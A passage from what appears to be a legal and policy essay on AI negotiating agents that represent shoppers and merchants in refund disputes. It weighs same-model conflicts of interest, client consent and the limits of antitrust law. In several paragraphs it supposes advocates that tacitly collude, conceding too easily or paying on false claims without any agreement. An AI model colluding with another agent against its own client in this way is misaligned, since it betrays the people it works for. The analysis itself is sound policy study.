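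The shoppers' company and the merchants' company might both build their advocates on the same model. Its developer would then earn from both sides, and the merchants' company might be by far the larger customer. Every change to the model would affect both advocates. If the developer trained the next version on both companies' files, what the shoppers' advocate had learned about its clients' limits could help the merchants' advocate bargain against them. The two advocates might also bargain less hard against each other just because they make decisions in similar ways.

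On the other view, the developer represents nobody. Each company writes its own instructions and keeps its own files, which the other company's copy of the model cannot read. The developer may charge the same fee whoever wins. Two lawyers may also have gone to the same law school and use the same legal database, but people don't consider that a conflict of interest.

A ban would also force some clients to switch to another model, perhaps a worse one. If three developers supplied 50%, 30% and 20% of the advocates on each side, and the platform matched them at random, 38% of disputes would have the same developer on both sides, and one client in each would have to switch. In Anthropic's staff market, users with a weaker model got worse prices.

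Two AI advocates most resemble lawyers at the same firm when one company runs both or trains on both sides' files. That company may profit from favouring one client, and it has the information to do so. When two independent companies merely license the same model, their advocates are, for confidentiality purposes, more like lawyers who attended the same law school. But copies of a model disagree with one another far less than law graduates do, and rules on confidentiality and divided loyalty do not address two advocates that share a tendency to concede too easily. A platform could learn more about that risk by comparing the results of same-model and mixed-model pairs on claims of known strength.

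Regulators could instead let clients consent to a shared model. Hylton sets out the usual arguments that clients who understand the risk of one lawyer acting for both sides should be free to accept it, unless the arrangement would damage the courts or public confidence in them. But a shopper is unlikely to study a notice about model weights before claiming $80, so her consent would mean little. Hylton proposes that lawyers disclose what the other side stands to gain from a conflict, as well as what the client might lose. The shopper would learn more from a notice that merchants pay $8 less per claim when one company runs both agents than from a general warning.

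### Where antitrust law fits poorly

Antitrust law targets collusion through agreements that restrain competition. *Agentic AI*, a briefing by the law firm Linklaters (Prompers, Ford and colleagues, 2026), explains that purely parallel conduct, without an agreement or concerted practice, is not in itself unlawful. This is already a difficulty with pricing agents that learn to follow one another, and it also arises when two advocates drift into paying half of every claim without agreeing to do so.

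Even if an agreement between the agents were proved, it would not necessarily restrain competition between the company that serves shoppers and the company that serves merchants, because they do not compete for the same customers. The shopper is harmed because her own agent represented her badly, which is a matter for the duty of loyalty.

Liability could also fall on the wrong party. European Union guidelines, quoted by Prompers and colleagues, treat a pricing algorithm like an employee or consultant working under a firm's control, so the firm cannot escape liability by blaming its software. This is fair in a price cartel, because the firm keeps the extra profit. Fines there can reach 10% of the firm's worldwide turnover. But when a merchant's advocate colludes by paying 40 dollars on a false claim, the merchant is the victim, and holding it responsible would punish it for its own loss.

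The company that operates the advocate is a better target. Prompers and colleagues expect competition authorities to ask whether a business could have predicted or prevented its agent's behaviour, and whether it had suitable oversight. The same questions would make sense for an operator accused of disloyalty, although the law applied would be one that protects clients rather than competition.

Antitrust law still has a role where operators compete for the same clients. If the two largest suppliers of refund agents to shoppers agreed to limit how hard their agents press, that would be an agreement between rivals, and shoppers would have no better supplier to switch to. Shared data can raise similar concerns. Rival suppliers that pooled their settlement records could learn how little the others were getting for their clients, and each would have less reason to try harder. The US Justice Department's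 settlement with RealPage, whose software helped landlords set rents, targeted the use of competitors' private information. Keppo and colleagues think their result on unequal data supports that approach.
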